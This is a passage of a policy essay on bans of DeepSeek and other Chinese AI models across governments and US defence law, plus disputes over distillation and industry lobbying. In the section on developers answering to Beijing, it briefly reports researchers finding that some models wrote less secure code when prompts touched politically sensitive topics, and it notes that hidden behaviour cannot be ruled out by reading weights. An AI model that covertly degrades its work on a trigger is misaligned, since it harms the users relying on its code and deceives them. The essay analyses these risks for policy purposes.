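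Australia's federal order, issued on 4 February 2025, is broader. It requires government bodies to "prevent the access, use or installation of" DeepSeek products, applications and web services, and to remove any they find (Australian Government, *Protective Security Directions under PSPF*). It covers public servants, politicians and their staff. Stephanie Foster, the head of the Home Affairs department, justified the order by citing DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to a foreign government's orders (InnovationAus, *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*).

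That reason doesn't apply to a copy of the weights on a department's own server either. The wording probably covers the copy anyway, because a model that DeepSeek publishes for download is naturally described as one of its products. The Victorian Government's version, the *Administrative Guideline*, removes most of the doubt because it covers products, applications, solutions and web services "supplied directly or indirectly by DeepSeek". A DeepSeek model that an agency downloaded from Hugging Face or rented from Microsoft would fit that description.

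| Measure | The app or website | The developer's API | Weights on a government server |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Banned | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Texas | Banned | Probably banned | Unclear |
| South Korean ministries | Blocked | Blocked | Unaffected |
| Czech Republic | Banned | Banned | Outside the warning, if local and cut off from DeepSeek |
| Taiwan | Banned | Banned | Probably banned |
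| Australia, federal | Banned | Banned | Probably banned |
| US Defense Department | Banned | Banned | Banned, unless the Secretary grants a waiver |

Outside Texas, the entries concern only DeepSeek, which makes some of these bans oddly narrow. If the worry is that a Chinese company stores officials' prompts in China, it applies equally to Moonshot's and Zhipu's apps. Yet Western Australia's direction expressly does not cover other AI products, which agencies must judge under the state's general AI policy (WA Government, 2025). Queensland took a more adaptable approach, replacing its DeepSeek policy within the same month with one on restricted applications in general (Queensland Government, *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy*, 2025).

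Bans on official devices also do not cover officials' own phones. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4*, for example, does not affect the use of DeepSeek on personal devices. A civil servant in Adelaide could therefore still paste a long document into the app at home to have it summarised, although other rules on handling official information may forbid that.

### Federal law in the United States

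The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced in February 2025, copied the approach of the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices. Under the bill, the White House budget office would write rules for removing the DeepSeek app, and any successor app or service from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, from agencies' systems. The bill allows exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

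Within months, members of Congress proposed wider restrictions. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from procuring any Chinese AI model, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. In June the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would bar agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to foreign adversaries without approval from Congress and the budget office, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

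Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, as far as public records show. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Supporters had more success with the defence authorisation act, which attracts many other measures because Congress passes it every year. In August 2025 Krishnamoorthi filed an amendment to it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) whose definitions covered executive agencies in general and AI from foreign adversaries. The final act, however, which the president signed on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025), bans DeepSeek only in defence and intelligence work.

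The main provision is AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, which gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The term means "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", or by High-Flyer or any company it owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 percent of. Unlike an app ban, this rule depends on who developed the model, so it forbids running the weights even on a Pentagon server with no connection to China. Contractors may not use covered AI on contracts with the department.

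Other Chinese developers are subject to a much weaker rule. The Secretary of Defense had to "consider" issuing guidance to remove AI that the Secretary finds to be a national security risk. The guidance would apply to AI made by companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies under those countries' control, and companies on certain US government lists. Contractors would have to follow it too, but there is no public sign that the Secretary has issued it.

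Several summaries miss this difference. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on all AI from the four countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* is similarly broad. If that reading were correct, a contractor using Qwen on a defence project would have been breaking the law since January. The statute's wording is the better guide, and it does not prohibit that use. Even so, a contractor whose lawyers rely on the summaries might well drop Qwen to be safe.

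The Secretary can waive either prohibition case by case for scientific research, for testing and other analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism, intelligence and military operations, or for "mission critical functions". The Secretary must then take any steps that seem necessary to reduce the risk. Because testing is not automatically exempt, a Navy laboratory that wanted to search DeepSeek's newest weights for hidden behaviour would need a waiver before installing them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, would not need one, because it belongs to the Commerce Department.

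A separate provision, section 6604, directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. No equivalent statute covers federal departments outside defence and intelligence, but some, including Commerce, have banned DeepSeek on their own devices.

The 2027 defence bill remained unfinished in early December. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, and that the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version the week before. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

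An amendment to the House bill, described in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, would require contractors that the military relies on for critical operations to report within 72 hours any hardware, software or firmware "manufactured by or linked to Chinese entities" that they discovered on covered networks. The House adopted the amendment by voice vote. It is more relevant to AI models than the bill's best-publicised measure on Chinese technology, which would require the Pentagon to start determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide (House Select Committee on China, *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA*, 2026).

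The Senate draft would require more information about foreign influence on contractors and about their operations in China. Its chapter on acquisition has separate sections against Chinese routers, televisions and optical fibre, but AI models do not appear in any of the chapter's section titles (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Either chamber could still add a wider ban in the final negotiations.

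### A contractor's coding tool

Suppose a company writing maintenance software for the US Navy pays for a coding assistant from an American start-up. The start-up made its model by fine-tuning a Chinese one, as Cursor's maker did with a model from Moonshot, but sells it under its own name. The contractor doesn't know this. Whether the contractor has broken any rule depends heavily on which Chinese model the start-up used.

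| Text | Status in early December 2026 | If the original was DeepSeek's | If the original was Moonshot's Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, ban on DeepSeek | Law | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Section 1532, guidance on other companies | Law, but no guidance is public | Already covered by the DeepSeek ban | Probably forbidden if guidance covers Kimi |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Pending | Probably outside the bill | Outside the bill |
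| No Adversarial AI Act | Pending | Probably outside the bill, since the Navy buys the code and not the model | The same |
| House 2027 bill, 72-hour reports | Passed by the House only | Reportable if found on a covered network | The same |

For the DeepSeek version, the dispute would be over the words "developed by". The start-up could argue that it developed the model it sells, and that Congress would have mentioned derivatives if it had meant to ban them, since it spelled out High-Flyer's ownership links in detail. The government could reply that almost everything in the altered file came from DeepSeek, so anyone using the start-up's model is also using DeepSeek's. The government's reading is more convincing for a lightly altered copy, because the start-up's reading would let anybody escape the ban with an hour of fine-tuning and a new name. It is weaker for a model that the start-up trained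 from scratch on DeepSeek's outputs, which would contain none of DeepSeek's weights.

Conversely, the same wording covers some smaller models that DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama. The ban applies because DeepSeek developed and published those versions, even though Meta, an American company, did most of the original training.

Section 1532 restricts a contractor only while it is performing a defence contract, and only in its use of banned AI "with respect to the performance" of that contract. Its engineers could still use a banned coding assistant on software for an airline. They could probably also deliver a library to the Navy that they had written with the assistant before the contract began, although that library would carry the same risk that the model might have introduced flaws as code written under the contract.

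Congress went further against Huawei in 2018. Under section 889 of that year's defence act, agencies generally may not contract with a company that relies on Huawei equipment, even if the company uses it only for non-government work. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* calls section 889 the most notable precedent for the DeepSeek ban. An equally broad DeepSeek ban would have made the contractor give up the assistant altogether. The narrower ban fits the argument for limiting bans to the state much better, although the contractor has to keep its government projects separate from its other work.

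Section 1532 has no exception for a contractor that didn't know what it was using. It also sets no penalty, so the consequences would come from the contract and from general law. The Navy could treat the use as a breach. If the contractor had also certified that it complied, it could face triple damages under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that asked the start-up and got a false written answer would be in a far better position than one that never asked.

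Asking the start-up is also the most practical way for the contractor to identify the original model. The contractor can require the start-up to name the model, promise that the answer is true and give notice before changing the model. Notice matters because a start-up that runs the assistant on its own servers can replace the model overnight. The contractor then sees only the assistant's answers, and a chatbot's account of its own origins is unreliable. If the contractor has the weights, its engineers can look for traces of the original model, though this is difficult after heavy modification. The House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components, along with a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*).

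The 72-hour reporting rule would add little here, because it depends on the contractor discovering Chinese software, and the Cloakroom's summary mentions no duty to search for it. A company that expected a discovery to cause trouble would have a reason not to look. The rule might also not cover an assistant running on the start-up's servers, because the model would not be on the contractor's network.

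Another part of the 2026 act may eventually help the Navy. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write security standards for AI, covering dangers such as poisoned training data and tampering, and to apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the department must weigh those standards against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and that Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy memo strongly favoured speed. Such standards would assess how well a contractor had secured its tool, which is useful to know whether the model is Chinese or American.

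### Evidence on compliance

Very little public evidence shows whether officials and contractors obey these bans. Western Australia required its agencies to report their compliance by 19 February 2025, but no results appear to be public. Section 1532 does not require the Pentagon to report how many copies it removed or waivers it granted.

Outsiders have struggled to track even the act's more visible requirements. The Pentagon was due to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and his co-authors could find no public confirmation by the end of June that it had done so. The act also orders an assessment of the department's main AI systems, which might reveal a forbidden model. That assessment isn't due until January 2028 and covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a small team's coding assistant.

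The evidence is better on why the Pentagon wanted a ban. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that defence employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot on work computers for at least two days before the department began blocking it. The department could detect that use because the computers were connecting to DeepSeek's servers. A renamed copy of the weights running on an internal machine would make no such connection, and software that checks devices for banned apps would probably miss it.

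## The case for excluding models by country of origin

Procurement bans leave private companies free to build on Chinese models. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, want the government to discourage that too. Their joint report of 20 November 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that American companies shouldn't rely on software whose developers a rival government can command, and that removing it later will cost far more than avoiding it now. This argument does not depend on any model failing a safety test.

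### Developers who answer to Beijing

In a foreword that the House Homeland Security Committee published with the report, the chairmen write that a company that adopts a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. They add that those people increasingly "answer to Beijing". *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) bases a similar warning on China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

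This argument is strongest when testing can't reliably detect unwanted behaviour. Nobody can rule out an unwanted instruction by reading a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so a buyer has to partly trust the maker. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that can't be sure of finding such behaviour has a reason to prefer a supplier that a hostile government can't order to add it.

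But the law gives Beijing much more power over some ways of using a Chinese model than others. It could order DeepSeek to hand over prompts typed into DeepSeek's own app, but it can't get Airbnb's customer conversations from Alibaba, because Alibaba never receives them. To use a downloaded model against Airbnb, Beijing would have had to interfere with it before Alibaba published the file, in a way that outsiders with the same file didn't notice.

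The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for these models. One, from July 2026, required a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek, and another called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, IANS reported. The committees point out that major American companies use some of the same model families. The tenders show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but any army can download them. Chinese military researchers have also built on Meta's Llama, and few people would distrust Meta for that reason.

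The chairmen's warning from South Korea has a similar weakness. Attackers breached several of the country's largest financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a serious argument against publishing such models at all, but a poor one for stopping American companies from using them, since the attackers would still have had a copy.

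### Cheap models and the Huawei precedent

The chairmen's main precedent is Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that their products threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying them because they were affordable and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace them. The chairmen see the same pattern in drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted these before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

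The carriers kept the savings from Huawei's low prices, while taxpayers paid for removing its equipment. This is the best reason for the government to get involved, because a company choosing a model has no incentive to consider how much its choice might add to the cost of a national clean-up. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank hawkish on China, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always" ignore security to get lower upfront costs.

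The committees believe China is creating this dependence deliberately. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap technology exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. According to this argument, the developers can charge more once customers depend on them. The chairmen see the new licence terms for large commercial users as the first step towards higher charges.

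Chinese models are cheap. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) put DeepSeek V4 at $0.87 per million output tokens and Kimi K3 at $15, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable. Subsidies can explain only part of the difference. An American host that sells a DeepSeek model gets the training for free but has to pay for its own chips and electricity, so the Chinese state isn't covering the cost of running it.

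Higher prices would also hurt less than they would with equipment that needs its maker's support. A company with a copy of Qwen under the Apache licence can keep using it for free, whatever Alibaba charges for the next version. If it kept the old version, it would fall behind competitors with newer models, but it would have time to find another supplier. DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models quickly, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending crews to cell towers.

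The chairmen expect removal to be harder this time because models are difficult to trace. Engineers can find a radio on a tower far more easily than a Moonshot model inside Cursor. This suggests that most of the money in a future clean-up would go on finding the models, so recording where they are is more urgent than forbidding them.

Dependence can also come from improvements to the models. Luong's paper for the US-China commission describes a cycle in which wide adoption of open models helps the developers make better ones. The commission calls the result a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", as quoted in The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Airbnb's private copies contribute little to this cycle because they send nothing back to Alibaba. People who publish better versions of Qwen or pay for Alibaba's API contribute much more.

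American companies that use Chinese open models have few others to switch to. In the latest independent ranking reviewed for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The inquiry therefore also considered whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. If the government excluded Chinese models today, many companies would have to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic, or do without.

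### From public warnings to an import ban

The committees make twelve recommendations, and the first group aims to build an American alternative. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairmen want a national open-weight initiative that would provide federal computing to American developers and make government agencies early customers. They also call for a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and penalties for copying American ones.

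The report's twelve recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Part of this has already happened. In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Although the report compares Chinese models to Huawei, published summaries of the recommendations mention no ban on ordinary private use, so Airbnb's assistant could keep running on Qwen.

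Other proposals in Washington range from a public warning to a complete import ban.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | Tell companies about the risks of Chinese models | Officials stopped an advisory in 2025; a bill with this aim advanced in September 2026 but is not law |
| Disclosure | Make companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | The administration has discussed it; no formal proposal is public |
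| AI bill of materials | List the models inside a product and where they came from | The House committees recommend it |
| Limits in critical infrastructure | Keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in sectors such as power and water | The House committees recommend it |
| Host liability | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for a breach | Officials stopped a draft order in 2025 |
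| Supply-chain rules | Use the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology against Chinese open models | Officials stopped draft rules in 2025 |
| Entity List | Add several Chinese AI laboratories to a trade blacklist | Officials stopped it in 2025, though Zhipu is already listed |
| Import ban | Forbid imports of AI developed in China | Senator Josh Hawley's bill is pending and lapses on 3 January 2027 |

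Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on unnamed sources, describes the four attempts that officials stopped in 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered the advisory, the White House considered the order on hosts, and the Commerce Department worked on the other two. The officials who blocked them feared that regulation would stifle innovation. By July 2026, some of these officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in Kimi K3.

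The host order would have been far stricter than it sounds. No company can guarantee that a large model is secure, even one it trained itself, so a cautious host would probably have dropped Chinese models altogether. Adding laboratories to the Entity List might have done less than its supporters hoped. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans still download its GLM models. The list mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, and how it affects the use of a model the company gives away is a legal question.

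The bill on public warnings would also promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before 3 January, it lapses too. The committees' recommendations have no legal force, so the next Congress would have to pass new bills to carry out many of them.

The disclosure plan became public two days before the House report. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb post their use of Chinese models on their websites. Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes an effort to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Moolenaar welcomed it. Airbnb replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly"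 on American models and that it uses Chinese ones only through American service providers.

Disclosure would cost little and leave the choice to customers. But a guest who reads "we use Qwen" on a website does not learn whether the model processes her messages or whether her data leaves the country. A company that bought a coding tool without knowing its origin could not disclose it. The government might also have to disclose its own use, since one of its websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

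A bill of materials would deal with unknown origins better. An analyst named Gogia, quoted by longform.social, suggests that it should record the original model, every later change, the training data and the country where the model runs, and that suppliers should update it continually. Anysphere could have recorded that Composer 2 began as a Moonshot model, but no one outside Moonshot could have listed the original model's training data. Any rule that excludes models by origin would need such a record, because otherwise it would apply only to companies that admit what they use.

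Hawley's bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, is the strictest proposal. He introduced it on 29 January 2025, at the height of the alarm over DeepSeek. It would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, with penalties from export-control law that include up to 20 years in prison. It would also ban exports of American AI to China and joint research with Chinese institutions. The bill would exclude Chinese models by origin alone, with no exception for those that pass a safety test.

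Supporters of restrictions have different motives. One of Axios's sources said that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. A company that would profit from a ban may still be right about security, but its financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, especially for the claim that Chinese developers copied its models.

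### The distillation dispute

A developer distils a strong model by sending it many questions, saving the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them, and training its own model to produce similar output. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing it to American models through false accounts and in breach of the terms of use. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips push it towards such methods.

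Anthropic published the most detailed evidence in February 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies*, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic used data about the requests to trace the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers at the company.

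On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The companies allegedly hid their location by going through resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development and alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

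The advisory lists the models copied and the abilities sought, but some of its details do not make sense. It names twelve American models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve, including GPT-5, came out later. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but they date this copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the twelve, came out in September 2025. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. These errors make the public version harder to rely on, but they do not refute the main charge, and the agencies may hold classified evidence.

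The advisory mainly recommends that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly worsen the answers those accounts receive, and share information with one another. It does not warn against using Chinese models, although the shelved 2025 advisory might have worked as such a warning. In May, Uren (2026) had doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's earlier plan would deter Chinese laboratories.

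Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the company's best-known denial after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the charge about Fable in July. Xian joked that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing is a good argument against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, but Moonshot had more than a month, because customers had been using Fable before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June shut it off. Developers also normally add distilled answers near the end of training, when a few weeks can be enough.

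China's government denied the charge too. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that, after the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength". In July, the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* had rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The ministry is right about how common distillation is. For example, Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

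If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total about 7 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, about 5,000 times as many. Distillation on that scale couldn't have given Kimi its general knowledge, but it could still have improved the model a great deal, because the last stages of training use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 by training existing models on about 800,000 examples.

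Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies do a lot of their own research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which would be odd for companies that mainly copied. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer doesn't need Claude or GPT. According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard technique together with fraud and jailbreaking.

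Some popular evidence that developers use false accounts to collect Claude's answers is weaker than it looks. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users noticed in January that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. This suggests that its training data included Claude's answers, but the developer could have collected them from the web, where they are common.

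Anthropic's account records make it likely that Moonshot and DeepSeek took a large number of Claude's answers by deception. The public evidence does not establish that this was central to how they built their models. The evidence is even weaker for Fable and K3, because Anthropic's February figures predate both.

### Copying as a reason to bar use

If the government proved that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, Anthropic would have a grievance, probably for a breach of its terms of use, since several of the experts Shen quotes point out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. It is less clear that a hospital using K3 would be in any more danger than before.

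Anthropic's safety argument is that illicit distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible because a developer can keep the useful answers and discard the refusals. Kratsios made a related claim in April about guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a tester can measure how often K3 refuses dangerous requests without knowing where Moonshot got its training data. Refusing too rarely would be a reason to restrict K3 even if Moonshot wrote every training example itself, and the copying adds nothing to the safety case if K3 refuses as reliably as Fable.

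Just Security instead stresses the danger that copied abilities will flow into Chinese military and intelligence systems. Barring American companies from using K3 would not take it away from the Chinese military. Detecting false accounts and closing down resellers to stop the copying would help more.

A ban could still discourage copying by making it less profitable. This is a reasonable argument for a trade penalty on the developer, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on those grounds. The argument depends on whether the developer earns anything from American use. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so ordering Airbnb to stop using it would hurt Airbnb far more than Alibaba. But Moonshot is seeking a share of what the large American clouds earn from K3, and losing that money would hurt it directly.

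## The case for keeping foreign weights available

Barring American companies from using Chinese weights would cost those companies money whether or not it hurt the Chinese developers. Many of the companies objected in July 2026, when Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 and reports suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models outright. A White House official called this "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The administration said it supported open-weight models in general, but it accused Moonshot of theft and threatened sanctions (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*).

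### Two letters to Washington

The newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and several senior officials on 22 July to ask the government to let American developers keep using open models that the rest of the world can already get, "with proportionate safeguards". The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the letter. "Proportionate safeguards" could cover anything from a warning label to a compulsory test. Harry Godfrey, the association's executive director, said he wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer".

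Two days later Nvidia and Microsoft led a second, better-known letter. The request for proportionate safeguards seems to come from the start-ups' letter. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes most of the sentence containing the request from that letter, and the phrase does not appear in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* treats the two letters as one and credits the request to the wider industry.

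The Nvidia letter began with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash, but not Anthropic.

These signatories asked for less than the start-ups did. They wanted the government to give researchers and small companies more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter never mentions China, so a company that wanted only American open models could have signed it. The letter is therefore poor evidence that 270 organisations want to keep Kimi available.

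### What users would lose

For start-ups, the main benefit is low price. In August the legal-technology company Harvey released Tenet, which it made by training Kimi K3 further on legal data. Harvey says Tenet costs less than a quarter as much to run as leading models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026). In their letter, the start-ups called a ban a "tax on intelligence" because foreign competitors would still have the cheaper models. They also cited a survey in which nearly half of founders said open-weight models powered their products, according to an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

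Suhail Doshi, the founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". That is hard to believe on this evidence, because the survey asked about open-weight models in general and DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models quickly. But DoorDash mainly delivers food, and a start-up whose whole product is AI would find it much harder to pay Fable's price, more than three times K3's, for every answer.

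The second benefit is privacy. *Why We Signed an Industry-Wide Letter on Open Weights* (2026), by the investment firm Emergence, stresses that a company with its own copy of a model can keep sensitive data in-house and fine-tune the model for its particular problem. A closed supplier can promise to protect a customer's data, but the customer still has to send it. In practice, many companies seem content with that promise. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's leadership plans to keep its most sensitive work with a closed American provider and give routine analytics to Chinese open models because they are much cheaper.

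Open weights also make a business less dependent on a few suppliers. A company that builds everything on one closed model must accept the supplier's prices and rules, and the June order against Anthropic showed that the government can cut off the supply overnight. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that foreign customers "will plan around that uncertainty", in some cases by adopting Chinese models. A downloaded model can't be cut off this way, although its developer might never publish the next version. Customers who rent a model as large as K3 can at least choose among several hosts.

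Researchers also need the weights, because having the file lets them examine a model's internals, change something and run the same test again, which closed suppliers rarely allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would make the models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else". The loss to research is a strong objection to a complete import ban like Senator Hawley's, but a weak one to limits on commercial use, because Congress could exempt research, as the bill against DeepSeek on government devices does for security research.

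### Who would profit

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the leading closed laboratories want the government to remove their competition. In a statement to Axios, he blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning those that want rules to shut out their rivals (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). On the All-In podcast, he said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

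Sacks argued that once an American company has trained Kimi further on its own data and runs it on its own servers, it is "not a Chinese model anymore". He also argued that calling such models tainted over unproven claims of theft would cripple American open-source development. He is right that the company sends no data to China, but further training may not remove everything a buyer might worry about in the original weights.

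Some evidence supports his charge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he expected the government to leave Chinese models legal but have "every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), so that using them would look risky. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants*, wonder whether he was predicting this or hoping for it. Sacks called it "completely unacceptable". The plan officials discussed in November, to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, would work much as Ball described.

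Both companies' public positions are milder than Sacks suggests. OpenAI signed the Nvidia letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that he opposed banning open models, which he considered protectionist and ineffective. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation and stronger safety testing of all models. The first two would mostly hinder Anthropic's Chinese rivals, but the testing would also apply to Claude. One of Axios's sources described private lobbying, which would be better evidence for Sacks's claim if it were confirmed.

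The other side has just as much money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on Nvidia less. Replit builds its service on other companies' models, so it would welcome cheaper ones. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* finds the same pattern across the original signatories, which either make open models or sell products used with them, such as Dell's servers. When models get cheaper, customers have more to spend on those products. Since both camps would profit from getting their way, their motives can't settle the question, and an actual attack is more informative.

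### The attack on Hugging Face

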